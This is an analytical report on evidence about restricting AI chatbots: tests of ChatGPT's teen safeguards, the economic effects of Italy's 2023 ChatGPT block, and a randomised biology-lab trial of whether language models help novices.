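| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

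In teen mode, ChatGPT missed 26% of the referrals the psychiatrists wanted, or about 52 of the 201, compared with about 46 before. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so a difference of six may well be due to chance. If we treat the prompts as independent, the 95% interval for the change runs from about 11 percentage points worse to 5 points better. Although the test is good evidence that ChatGPT missed about a quarter of warranted referrals, it is poor evidence that teen mode changed that number.

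The fall in hotline referrals is harder to attribute to chance, because referrals changed sharply on particular topics. The share of responses that named a hotline fell from 63% before the launch to 3% afterwards for depression prompts, and rose from 4% to 58% for substance use prompts. ChatGPT had changed, but the teen mode may not have been the cause. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI could have updated the underlying model between July and late September, which would also have affected adults' accounts.

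Testers could have separated the two explanations by sending the same prompts from a comparison group of adult accounts, say ones registered to 30-year-olds, in both periods. If the share of responses naming a hotline had also fallen by 10 points for those accounts, the model update would be the likely cause, while no change would point to the teen mode. The institute did use some accounts registered to 19-year-olds, but only after the launch and for a different purpose.

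OpenAI disputes what these prompts suggest. According to The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning*, the company says its own aggregated data show that ChatGPT displayed hotline resources to under-18s more often during the period. Both claims could be true, because real teenagers do not bring up the institute's 13 conditions in the same proportions as its testers did. ChatGPT may also display more hotlines because more teenagers are in crisis, or because it displays them when they aren't needed. The institute found that ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, none of which called for one.

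### The dispute over parental alerts

The most serious finding was that no parent account received an alert, even though every test conversation contained explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each one to a parent's account, and talked to ChatGPT as one of four invented teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour.

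The institute received four alerts elsewhere in its testing, all on accounts where testers had discussed sensitive topics for weeks. Before the launch, one alert arrived three hours after the first crisis-level message and another arrived three days after. After the launch, two arrived within an hour of the testing on those topics. That is an improvement on November 2025, when alerts took from 24 to more than 48 hours and some never came, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

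OpenAI replied that alerts do not work immediately after a parent and teenager link their accounts. When it reviewed a draft of the institute's report, it put the delay at about three hours. In a statement quoted in Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), it claimed that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete". If so, the tests would not show whether alerts work as designed. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that OpenAI also said a technical issue may have delayed messages.

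The institute checked its accounts and found some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, told NPR that several had been linked for longer than the activation period "and still provided no notifications", according to KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*. The institute also said it had checked with OpenAI before the tests and confirmed that the teen features were fully launched, according to Daily Sabah.

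OpenAI's objection is a fair reason to discard the accounts linked for less than three hours. The strength of the remaining evidence depends on how many accounts "several" means. By the same calculation as for robotaxi miles without a death, five accounts where an explicit disclosure triggered no alert would rule out an alert rate above 45%, while two would rule out only rates above 78%.

The delay also weakens the institute's own explanation, that alerts depend on weeks of accumulated history and not on the severity of what a teenager says. An account used for weeks of testing may also have been linked for weeks. The accounts that produced alerts differed from most of the silent ones in both history and time linked, so the alerts alone cannot show which mattered. Only the silent accounts linked for more than three hours support the history explanation, and it is unclear how many there were.

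OpenAI is partly to blame for the confusion. According to the institute, the company updated its help page to mention the delay only after reviewing the draft. *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* now says it may take "up to a few hours" after linking before alerts can be sent. A parent who linked accounts in early September because of a frightening conversation that afternoon would reasonably have expected an alert that evening.

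An inexpensive test could settle this part of the dispute. Testers could create forty accounts and use a random half of them to discuss sensitive topics for several weeks before linking any to a parent. After linking, they could start the crisis conversation immediately on half of each group and a day later on the other half. If the ten new accounts tested after a day produced no alerts, that would exclude an alert rate above about 26%, and OpenAI could no longer blame the delay. If those accounts produced alerts and the ones tested immediately did not, OpenAI would be right about the delay.

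The test's results could still be misleading, because OpenAI's trained reviewers check serious concerns about self-harm and disordered eating before the company alerts a parent. A reviewer might recognise a script as a test and send no alert, but send one for a real teenager. OpenAI could rule this out by agreeing to the test in advance and disclosing afterwards what its reviewers decided.

Both sides have interests at stake. The institute receives some of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation, though it says OpenAI had no say over the findings. Common Sense Media also sponsored Adam's Law, a California law that OpenAI endorsed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide.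 It takes effect in July 2027. The institute says ChatGPT failed tests tied to the law's requirements on crisis referrals, parental alerts and age checks.

### Working as promised and making teenagers safer

A scripted test can show whether ChatGPT does what OpenAI promised. But no teenagers took part in this one, so it could not show whether keeping those promises would make teenagers safer.

If OpenAI fixed the alerts so that they reached every parent within ten minutes, some parents would get their child to a doctor in time. But one of the institute's personas was a suicidal 14-year-old living with an abusive father, and for a real girl in her position, an alert to him could be dangerous. Other teenagers might stop confiding in ChatGPT once they knew a parent could find out, and either talk to a person instead or move to a chatbot that doesn't send alerts. The overall effect depends on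 how many families fall into each group, which a test with invented teenagers cannot measure.

The same applies to hotline referrals. OpenAI could score 100% on the institute's measure by adding a hotline number to every response, but the institute warns that teenagers who see too many unnecessary referrals may stop reading them. As a proxy outcome, the referral rate is most useful for catching failures, such as the 3% on depression, and much less useful as a target.

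The institute also recommends that OpenAI turn off teenagers' access until independent tests show that the safeguards work. Whether that would protect teenagers depends on what they would do instead, but the institute compared ChatGPT only with an earlier version and with OpenAI's promises. In Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk*, Ugur Kale, who studies educational technology at Indiana University, says that if people block one tool "there will be tons of other tools out there". If teenagers moved to a chatbot that missed half of the warranted referrals, turning off ChatGPT would leave them worse off. If they talked to their parents or friends instead, they might be better off even if ChatGPT had passed every test.

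The institute can still reasonably argue that a company should prove its safeguards work before advertising them to parents. That argument is about who should bear the burden of proof, so it doesn't require an estimate of how many teenagers ChatGPT harms.

### A randomised study of adults

The best-known randomised evidence on emotional reliance comes from adults. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a 2025 paper by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reports a four-week experiment with 981 adults. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal conversations, non-personal conversations or conversations on any topic. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

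At first the voice versions seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than conversations about anything they liked, but tended to make them less dependent. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whichever version they had.

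That last finding does not show that limits would reduce loneliness, because the researchers did not randomise how much people used the chatbot. Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may talk to chatbots more, and a limit would help only in the first case.

The randomised comparisons avoid this problem, but they do not measure the effect of a ban. Every participant had a chatbot, so the experiment could show whether voice is better or worse than text, but not whether either is better or worse than no chatbot. A regulator considering a ban for 15-year-olds would also have to assume that people that age respond as adults do, and that four weeks is long enough for dependence to develop.

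The experiment was also too small to find modest differences between particular combinations of chatbot and conversation. It had three kinds of each, making nine groups of about 109 people. By Lehr's formula, a comparison between two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.38 standard deviations, which is more than twice the average effect of social media limits on adults' well-being. Comparing everyone who had one kind of chatbot with everyone who had another lowers the detectable difference to 0.22 standard deviations.

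### What stays hidden

Much of what matters would be hard to observe even in a randomised trial with teenagers. Parents cannot reliably report their teenagers' chatbot use. In a Pew Research Center survey (2026), 64% of American teenagers said they used chatbots, but only about half of parents said their teenager did. In the same survey, 12% of teenagers said they had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, which they may be especially unwilling to discuss with a parent or an interviewer. Parents who link their account to their teenager's still cannot read the conversations. OpenAI has good reasons for this, but it means parents cannot report what an alert misses.

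OpenAI can read more of teenagers' chats than parents can, but only if it knows which users are teenagers. The institute's testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then behaved like young teenagers. Over seven days they sent roughly 1,000 prompts about middle school, puberty and locker combinations, and sometimes said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched the accounts to the teen mode.

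Teenagers who give false ages can distort OpenAI's usage figures as well as weaken the restriction. Suppose 90 teenagers use ChatGPT for 10 minutes a day and another 10 use it for an hour, an average of 15 minutes. If the 10 heavy users dislike the teen mode and open accounts as adults, the average for known teenagers falls to 10 minutes, even though nobody is using ChatGPT less. The teen mode's safety record would probably improve too, because the teenagers most attached to the chatbot would no longer be in it.

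Teenagers can open a second account with only another email address, or use ChatGPT without logging in, as Consumer Reports points out. OpenAI has no data on teenagers after they move to another company's chatbot. Character.AI has the same problem with the roughly 2 million users its ban affected. A company can see that users stopped chatting on its app, but to learn where they went, it would have to ask them or get data from its competitors.

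When OpenAI announced the teen mode, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how many families had linked their accounts and how often the system fails to send an alert when it should. Parents are alerted to a crisis only if the accounts are linked and the system sends an alert. If a fifth of teenagers had linked accounts, and alerts followed half of the crises in those accounts, parents would be alerted to one crisis in ten. OpenAI can count the linked accounts exactly, and it can estimate the missed alerts by having clinicians read a random sample of conversations that its software did not flag. The sample would have to be large because crises are rare.

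Like the overdoses in the medicine chatbot example, suicides and other severe harms are too rare for most trials to measure. OpenAI is unusual in having enough users to try. In one week, nearly 1.2 million teenagers used just one of ChatGPT's learning tools, more than the million or so people the overdose trial needed. But the deaths and injuries appear in hospital and coroners' records, not in OpenAI's. To count them, somebody would have to link those records to teenagers' accounts in both the restricted and comparison groups, with their families' consent.

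## Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT in 2023

Children's access to ChatGPT was also part of a dispute in Italy in 2023, four months after OpenAI released the chatbot. On 30 March Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It announced the order the next day, and OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy, as IRIS Legal Observations records. The block lasted four weeks. Because it cut off Italy but not its neighbours, economists used it as an experiment, although nobody had planned it as one.

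A bug prompted the order. On 20 March it had shown some users the titles of other people's chats, and it may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers, including 440 Italians. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which it later fined OpenAI, describes objections that went beyond the bug. The authority argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data and had not properly told people about it. It also objected that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI required users to be at least 13 but did not check anyone's age, so younger children could get unsuitable answers.

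On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, most of them by the end of the month. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day. These were the main demands and OpenAI's responses, some of which came later:

| What the Garante asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| A notice explaining how it trains models on personal data | Published one and linked to it from the home, login and registration pages |
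| A way for users and non-users to object | Added an online form for people in Europe |
| Correction of false personal information, or deletion if correction was impossible | Accepted requests, but was still researching how to make corrections |
| An age gate to keep out minors, based on the age they declared | Refused under-13s, and asked 13- to 17-year-olds to confirm that a parent had agreed |
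| Stronger age verification by 30 September | Hired a company, Yoti, to check the ages of users in Italy |
| An information campaign agreed with the Garante | Ran newspaper notices and an interview without agreeing them first |

### The fine and the court ruling

On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. The fine covered OpenAI's failure to report the bug to the Garante, the lack of an identified legal basis for training when ChatGPT launched, poor privacy information, missing age checks and the inadequate campaign of 2023. It did not cover false information about people. The Garante left Ireland's data protection authority to judge whether the legal basis OpenAI eventually chose was valid.

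A judge in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, a company with a base in the EU generally deals with one lead authority for processing that affects several countries. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary became that base on 15 February 2024, while the Garante's case was still open. The judge held that the Garante should then have handed the case to the Irish authority.

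The judge did not examine OpenAI's nine other objections. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision, but the ruling leaves open whether OpenAI broke privacy law in 2023. The judge also did not review the original block, because OpenAI had challenged only the 2024 decision.

### What happened to programmers' output

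*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), published three weeks after the order, estimated the order's effect on software developers. The study covered 8,193 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Of these, 1,786 were in Italy and the rest were in Austria and France. GitHub keeps a public, timestamped record of activity in open projects. The main measure was whether a developer published a release, a finished version of a program that others can install, on a given day.

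They used difference-in-differences to compare the Monday and Tuesday before the block with the first Monday and Tuesday after it. These are the results for developers who listed an employer or other organisation:

- In Austria and France, the number of developers publishing a release on a given day rose by 2 per 1,000.
- In Italy it fell by 10 per 1,000.
- If the Italian figure would otherwise have risen by 2 as well, the block lowered it by 12.

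The average was 24 per 1,000, so a drop of 12 is about half. Subtracting the change in Austria and France removes the effect of anything that affected all three countries, such as the approach of Easter, but not of anything else that happened only in Italy that week. To check for this, Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at activities that ChatGPT could hardly help with, such as adding a member to a project, and found no change.

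The halving still rests on very few releases. The sample had about 960 Italian developers who listed an organisation, so a daily drop of 12 releases per 1,000 developers amounts to about 23 fewer releases over two days. The reported standard error implies a 95% interval from roughly 10% fewer releases to 90% fewer. Broader measures, such as the number of code changes, showed no significant effect, and neither did releases by developers who listed no organisation. "Output fell by half" therefore overstates the finding, which is a drop in one rare kind of output among some of the developers.

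The evidence for a recovery is even weaker. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that developers had returned to normal because the estimated drop over three later working days was 3 per 1,000 and not statistically significant. But the confidence interval runs from a drop of about 11 to a rise of about 5, so releases could still have been more than 40% below normal.

### A synthetic Italy

Kreitmeir and Raschky thought developers had recovered by getting around the block, most obviously with a VPN or Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. To test this, they compared Google searches about VPNs and the number of Tor users in Italy with those in other EU countries.

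Austria and France might be a poor guide to how interest in VPNs would have changed in Italy without the block. A synthetic control replaces them with a weighted average of countries, with the weights chosen so that the average closely matches Italy before the block. Suppose that on every day in March, Italy's score for VPN searches equalled 60% of Spain's plus 40% of Germany's. If Spain scores 30 and Germany 20 on the first Monday of the block, the synthetic Italy scores 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20, or 26. If the real Italy scores 78, the estimated effect is 52 points.

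Kreitmeir and Raschky used a more flexible version. It estimates the ups and downs that the other countries share, rather than choosing fixed weights, and then uses Italy's record before the block to estimate how strongly Italy responds to each. Both versions assume that Italy's relationship to the other countries would have continued without the block. A close match over many earlier days makes this assumption more believable, but here the earlier record covered only about three weeks.

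On the first Monday, Google's index of VPN searches in Italy was 52 points above the prediction, and over the week it averaged 21 points above. Google scales the index separately for each country, here from 0 to 100, so the points are not percentages of all Italian searches. The number of people using Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points that are harder to block, rose by about 10%. Use of Tor's ordinary entry points did not detectably change.

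The block clearly made Italians look for ways around it. We cannot tell from the data how many succeeded, or how many of the new Tor users wanted ChatGPT. Searches fell back after a few days, which we would expect whether people had found a VPN or given up.

The same two economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, later reached a very different conclusion about productivity. In *The heterogeneous productivity effects of generative AI*, they used data on 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced Italian developers produced more and better code in the days after the block began. Experienced developers' overall output did not systematically change, apart from small effects on routine tasks such as debugging. This may be because ChatGPT makes mistakes that beginners struggle to notice and then spend a long time fixing.

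The later analysis deserves more weight because it has over four times as many users and measures quality as well as quantity. But a minister would have concluded from the first version that the block halved output, and from the second that it helped beginners. The block happened once, in one country, and the conclusion depended heavily on which developers and kinds of output the economists examined. Economists cannot register their measures before a surprise event, but they can do so before they look at the data.

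### What a 9% fall in share prices can mean

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, used share prices to estimate the cost of the block. They matched 228 Italian companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in the EU and in Britain. They separated industries where ChatGPT could do or speed up much of the work, such as information and professional services, from less exposed ones.

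Their main estimate is that the block made shares in exposed Italian firms underperform by about 9%. This is also a difference-in-differences, but it compares types of firm instead of dates. Outside Italy, shares in exposed firms did 4.7% better than shares in less exposed firms during the block. In Italy, they did about 4% worse. More than half of the 8.7% gap comes from exposed firms doing well in other countries. If exposed Italian firms would have missed that rally anyway, the effect of the block was much smaller.

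Four weeks without ChatGPT could not plausibly have cost these firms 9% of their value. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect over many years. If a firm is worth 15 times its annual profit, one month's profit is 1/180 of its value, so losing all of it should lower the share price by only about 0.6%.

Investors may instead have feared that Italy would keep restricting AI. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest this because exposed firms' shares did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Unrelated bad news could also explain the fall, especially since the estimate gives large companies more weight. To check whether exposed firms simply react more strongly to bad news about Italy, the researchers examined what happened when the outlook for the government's credit rating worsened in August 2022, and found no similar fall. That check cannot rule out problems specific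 to a few firms in April 2023. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly.

Their comparison of financial analysts is more convincing evidence that losing ChatGPT affected office work. Analysts based in Italy became 10.9% less likely to issue forecasts than analysts abroad who followed the same Italian companies. The companies' own troubles cannot explain that gap, although local holidays might explain some of it. Bertomeu and colleagues also note that large companies often restrict what employees can install, while many programmers can set up a VPN themselves. The block may therefore have kept analysts off ChatGPT for much longer than programmers.

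### What nobody measured

Both studies used existing records of GitHub timestamps, share prices, search indexes and Tor user counts. These records are available daily and cover other countries too, so they are well suited to difference-in-differences analysis. There are no comparable public records of children reading unsuitable answers or of false statements about private individuals. As a result, the studies measured the economic cost of the block and attempts to get around it, but no published study seems to have measured whether the block protected anyone. A comparison of costs and benefits could easily treat these unmeasured benefits as zero by mistake.

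OpenAI made a similar inference when defending itself to the Garante. It said it had received no complaints or privacy requests between November 2022 and March 2023, so users had presumably suffered no harm. But its privacy policy was available only in English and did not explain the training, and people who had never used ChatGPT had no way to opt out. People who don't know that a company has used their data will not complain about it, so counting complaints would have detected only a very small share of any harm.

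The block could not have reduced some of the disputed harms. OpenAI had fixed the bug ten days before the order and had already trained its models on Italians' data. Someone in Paris could still ask ChatGPT about a resident of Naples and get a false answer. The block could reduce only new use from Italy, by children or adults, and anyone who got around it with a VPN still gave OpenAI their conversations.

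Researchers would have needed to survey children in Italy and a comparison country before and during the block to learn whether it reduced children's use of ChatGPT. The Garante's urgent order left no time for an earlier survey, and OpenAI's records could not replace one because the company had not asked users their age. The stronger age verification offered a better opportunity because the Garante set the deadline for it more than five months ahead and OpenAI introduced it only for users in Italy. In September 2023, researchers could have asked children in Italy and Spain about their use of ChatGPT, then asked again two months later.

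Suppose 5% of under-13s in both countries used ChatGPT at first, and age verification halved that share in Italy. Comparing the two countries only after the change would require about 920 children in each, by Lehr's formula. A difference-in-differences uses four samples, one for each country in each round, and each adds chance variation, so it would require about 2,100 children per sample, or 8,400 interviews in all. That would be a large survey but not an unusual one, and interviewing children directly would also count those who used a VPN or a parent's account.

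Testing whether ChatGPT gives false information about people would cost less. Researchers could recruit 400 Italians, ask ChatGPT about each of them and have them mark the errors. A random half would then send OpenAI correction requests, and the researchers would repeat the questions a month later. If errors fell only for the people who had sent requests, the remedy the Garante demanded would be working. OpenAI could also have measured workarounds far better than a search index can by counting accounts that were active from Italy in March and from foreign IP addresses in April.

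### Whether the block achieved its legal aim

The Garante wanted OpenAI to comply with the GDPR, and much of that is easy to observe, for example by checking whether a form is on the website. OpenAI confirmed to the Garante that it gave non-users a way to opt out only after the authority intervened. According to the Garante, OpenAI also committed to considering age verification only after the April order. Other changes were already under way. In February 2023, OpenAI had drafted an assessment of its legal basis and given users an opt-out form. The threat of staying blocked therefore probably accounts for the age checks and the non-users' opt-out, but may only have sped up the rest.

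Compliance was also incomplete. OpenAI could not reliably correct false statements about people, so when a correction failed, it kept the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. The April age gate relied on the date of birth a user typed in, which an 11-year-old could easily falsify. The 2026 annulment removed the fine but did not reverse the changes, which OpenAI had told the Garante had become part of how it operated.

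OpenAI offered its objection and deletion form across Europe, although the Garante had required one only for people connecting from Italy. This extended the protection to many more people, but it also meant that Austria and France could no longer serve as a comparison group for testing whether the form worked.

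## A biology laboratory trial with and without language models

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Cambridge, Massachusetts, withheld language models from half of a group of volunteers and observed both halves working in a laboratory for eight weeks. When Italy lost access to ChatGPT, nobody could observe what people did without it.

The trial arose from a dispute about biological weapons. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Some biosecurity specialists feared that a model could coach an untrained person through dangerous laboratory work, in which case limiting access to models would lower the risk of an attack. Sceptics replied that much of the skill comes from practice, which written advice cannot replace. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened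 their safeguards that year because they could no longer rule out that their models would help an untrained person do such work, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

Researchers call the help a model gives "uplift". Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define it as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools, such as search engines, already allow. They measure it as a ratio:

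U = performance with the model / performance without it

If U is 1, the model makes no difference, and if U is 2, it doubles performance. An uplift trial of models also tests a restriction on them, because one group has no access to them. If people do equally well without models, restricting access cannot make those people less dangerous.

The restriction in this trial was stricter than any company could impose, because the restricted volunteers could not use any company's models, and a company can limit only its own. Companies also usually leave the model available and add safety classifiers, which are software that blocks dangerous requests. The other volunteers used models with these classifiers switched off. The trial therefore estimates the most that classifiers could achieve with volunteers like these, not how well they work.

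### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the trial's results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Active Site, a nonprofit, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Earlier laboratory trials had eight or ten participants, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

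The volunteers worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the volunteers had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks used harmless materials to model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

Volunteers complied with the restriction far better than families did in Britain's household pilot, where 41% of restricted families changed or broke their limit. Active Site blocked language models on its laptops and network, and blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an expert. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 restricted volunteers admitted to using AI occasionally, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from, but the volunteers knew their own group, so their expectations of AI could have affected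 how they worked.

### Four people against five

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). These are the results for each task, with counts that we calculated from the reported differences and ratios:

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and models (77 people) | Ratio of success rates |
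|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids accurately | 59 | 63 | 1.05 |
| Growing cells (core) | 42 | 53 | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 14 | 12 | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 9 | 14 | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 5 | 8 | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 5 | 4 | 0.79 |

The 95% interval for the main ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. If two more people with models had finished, the group with models would have had the higher success rate.

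None of the differences between the full groups was statistically significant. The difference in success at growing cells came closest, and people with models also finished that task about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 51 of the 64 with models grew cells successfully, compared with 40 of the 64 without, a significant difference. But these two groups may not be comparable, because having a model could affect who keeps attending. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, which makes a significant result more likely to occur by chance.

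The researchers had expected many more people to finish. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would complete the core tasks without models and 40.4% with them. A panel of subject experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, expected 12% and 27%. Because only 6.6% finished without models, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By Lehr's formula, detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% requires about 330 people per group, and detecting a rise to 1.4 times the original rate requires about 1,700. Each participant would need a laboratory place for eight weeks.

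### Where the figure of 1.4 comes from

Because only nine people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues looked for a more sensitive measure after seeing the results. They fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks, which together had 279 successes. The model treats the effects on different tasks as related but not identical, so the estimate for a task with few successes also draws on data from the others. It also accounts for differences in the volunteers' ability.

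From this they estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 out of 100 novices can do a task with the internet alone, the estimate implies that 28 could do it with models. The interval runs from 15 to 52, which includes both no effect (20) and a doubling (40). Under the statistical model, the probability that language models help at all is 85.5%.

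The 1.42 is for a single task, though people often quote such figures as if they applied to the whole project. For completing all three core tasks, the same statistical model gives 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Modest effects at each step can, in principle, compound. If a project has three independent steps and language models multiply the chance of success at each by 1.42, they multiply the chance of finishing by 1.42³, or about 2.9. But that requires help at every step, and the volunteers with language models did no better at assembling DNA.

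Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of them, a larger share of the people with models than of those without had completed the step. Only people who finish the early steps can reach the later ones, so one early lead can be counted many times. The consistent lead is therefore weaker evidence against chance than it would be if the steps were independent. In an analysis that allows for this, the estimated probability that models helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

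What people did is more informative than the count of steps. When assembling DNA, people with models submitted their first request for materials sooner, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. This suggests that models helped people get started and then gave them bad advice. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends this kind of description in place of hypothesis tests.

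### How much uplift the trial can exclude

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that language models gave novices no significant advantage on the core tasks, though the trend was positive. People who find the first result reassuring can point out that about 95% of novices failed to finish even with the best models of mid-2025 and the safety classifiers off. Others can cite the trend and reply that a trial with nine completions would probably have missed a doubling of the completion rate.

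Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to decide between such readings. Researchers should state beforehand the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, then claim safety only if the data exclude an uplift that large. Their example threshold is a fivefold increase. Active Site's trial would support a claim of safety at that threshold for novices using mid-2025 models, but not if the threshold were a doubling, because the upper limit on uplift is 2.62 for both the core tasks and the typical task.

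The choice of threshold depends on how much an increase in novices' skill would raise the risk of an attack. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Someone who accepts that estimate might still want to restrict models even if the uplift were much smaller, since an outbreak could kill millions of people.

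The forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they learned the trial's results. This is rare direct evidence that a trial can narrow a disagreement about safety. But the forecasters also learned one another's forecasts, and people often move towards the group's view once they know it. The institute could have separated the two influences by showing a random half of the forecasters only the trial's results.

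### From student volunteers to attackers

Language models gave novices a much larger advantage on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models outperformed novices who had only the internet and, on some tasks, experts. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* compares several studies, including a computer-based trial of 57 novices whose accuracy was 4.16 times as high with models.

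That trial used several of the same models as the laboratory trial, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so newer models cannot explain the difference in results. Differences in the tasks are a more likely explanation. A regulator who saw only the computer-based result would expect much more from a restriction than one who saw only the laboratory result.

Laboratory work is closer to the feared harm than answering questions, but it is still a proxy. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. A real attacker would have to obtain the supplies, complete the full tasks and combine the steps, and models might help more with planning and buying than with handling cells. There are also other ways to cause harm with biology, and a trial of one provides little evidence about the rest.

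Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking proxies against each other. If performance on one safe task predicts performance on similar safe tasks, researchers have some reason to extend the result to a dangerous task that resembles them. They suggest that a proxy should explain at least a quarter of the variation in the other tasks. This threshold would expose a useless proxy, but it is low, and nobody can ethically check a proxy against the dangerous task itself.

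The volunteers may also be the wrong people to study. Active Site paid students by the hour, while an attacker might work for years or already have some training. Models might help a trained person more than a novice, because a trained person can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, but a trained person also needs less help. Finding out which effect is larger would take a trial with trained biologists. A restriction aimed at novices could miss the people models help most.

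### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The volunteers with models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, warns that participants may not realise they can show a model photographs of their experiments. Most of the specialists interviewed for the standard thought that participants in a test of a model's maximum capability should be trained to use models or already familiar with them. Active Site gave everyone four hours of general training before assigning the groups, which may not have been enough.

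People who used models more were not clearly better at growing cells, but the data are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit. The researchers also did not randomise the amount of use, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, people with models became less confident that the models helped, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

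How long the trial remains reassuring depends on why the models helped so little. Smarter models could help much more if the problem was wrong advice, but they would add little if text cannot teach people to handle cells. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans in November 2026, presents an analysis by the nonprofit SecureBio and RAND of the volunteers' conversations with the models. The analysis found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, including the wrong materials and the wrong method for assembling DNA, and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. The trial's results are consistent with these findings. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it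 depends on hands-on skill, yet 42 of the 76 people without models managed it.

This weakens the case for treating the 2025 result as reassurance about 2026 models. It does not show how many more people would have finished, because a volunteer has to ask the right question, trust the right answer and then carry it out. The newest models also still make poor laboratory decisions in some settings. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 real laboratory decisions, giving them the records available at the time and asking what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. But a model that is poor at choosing the next experiment in original research could still be good at helping someone follow an established procedure.

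### When the models and the people keep changing

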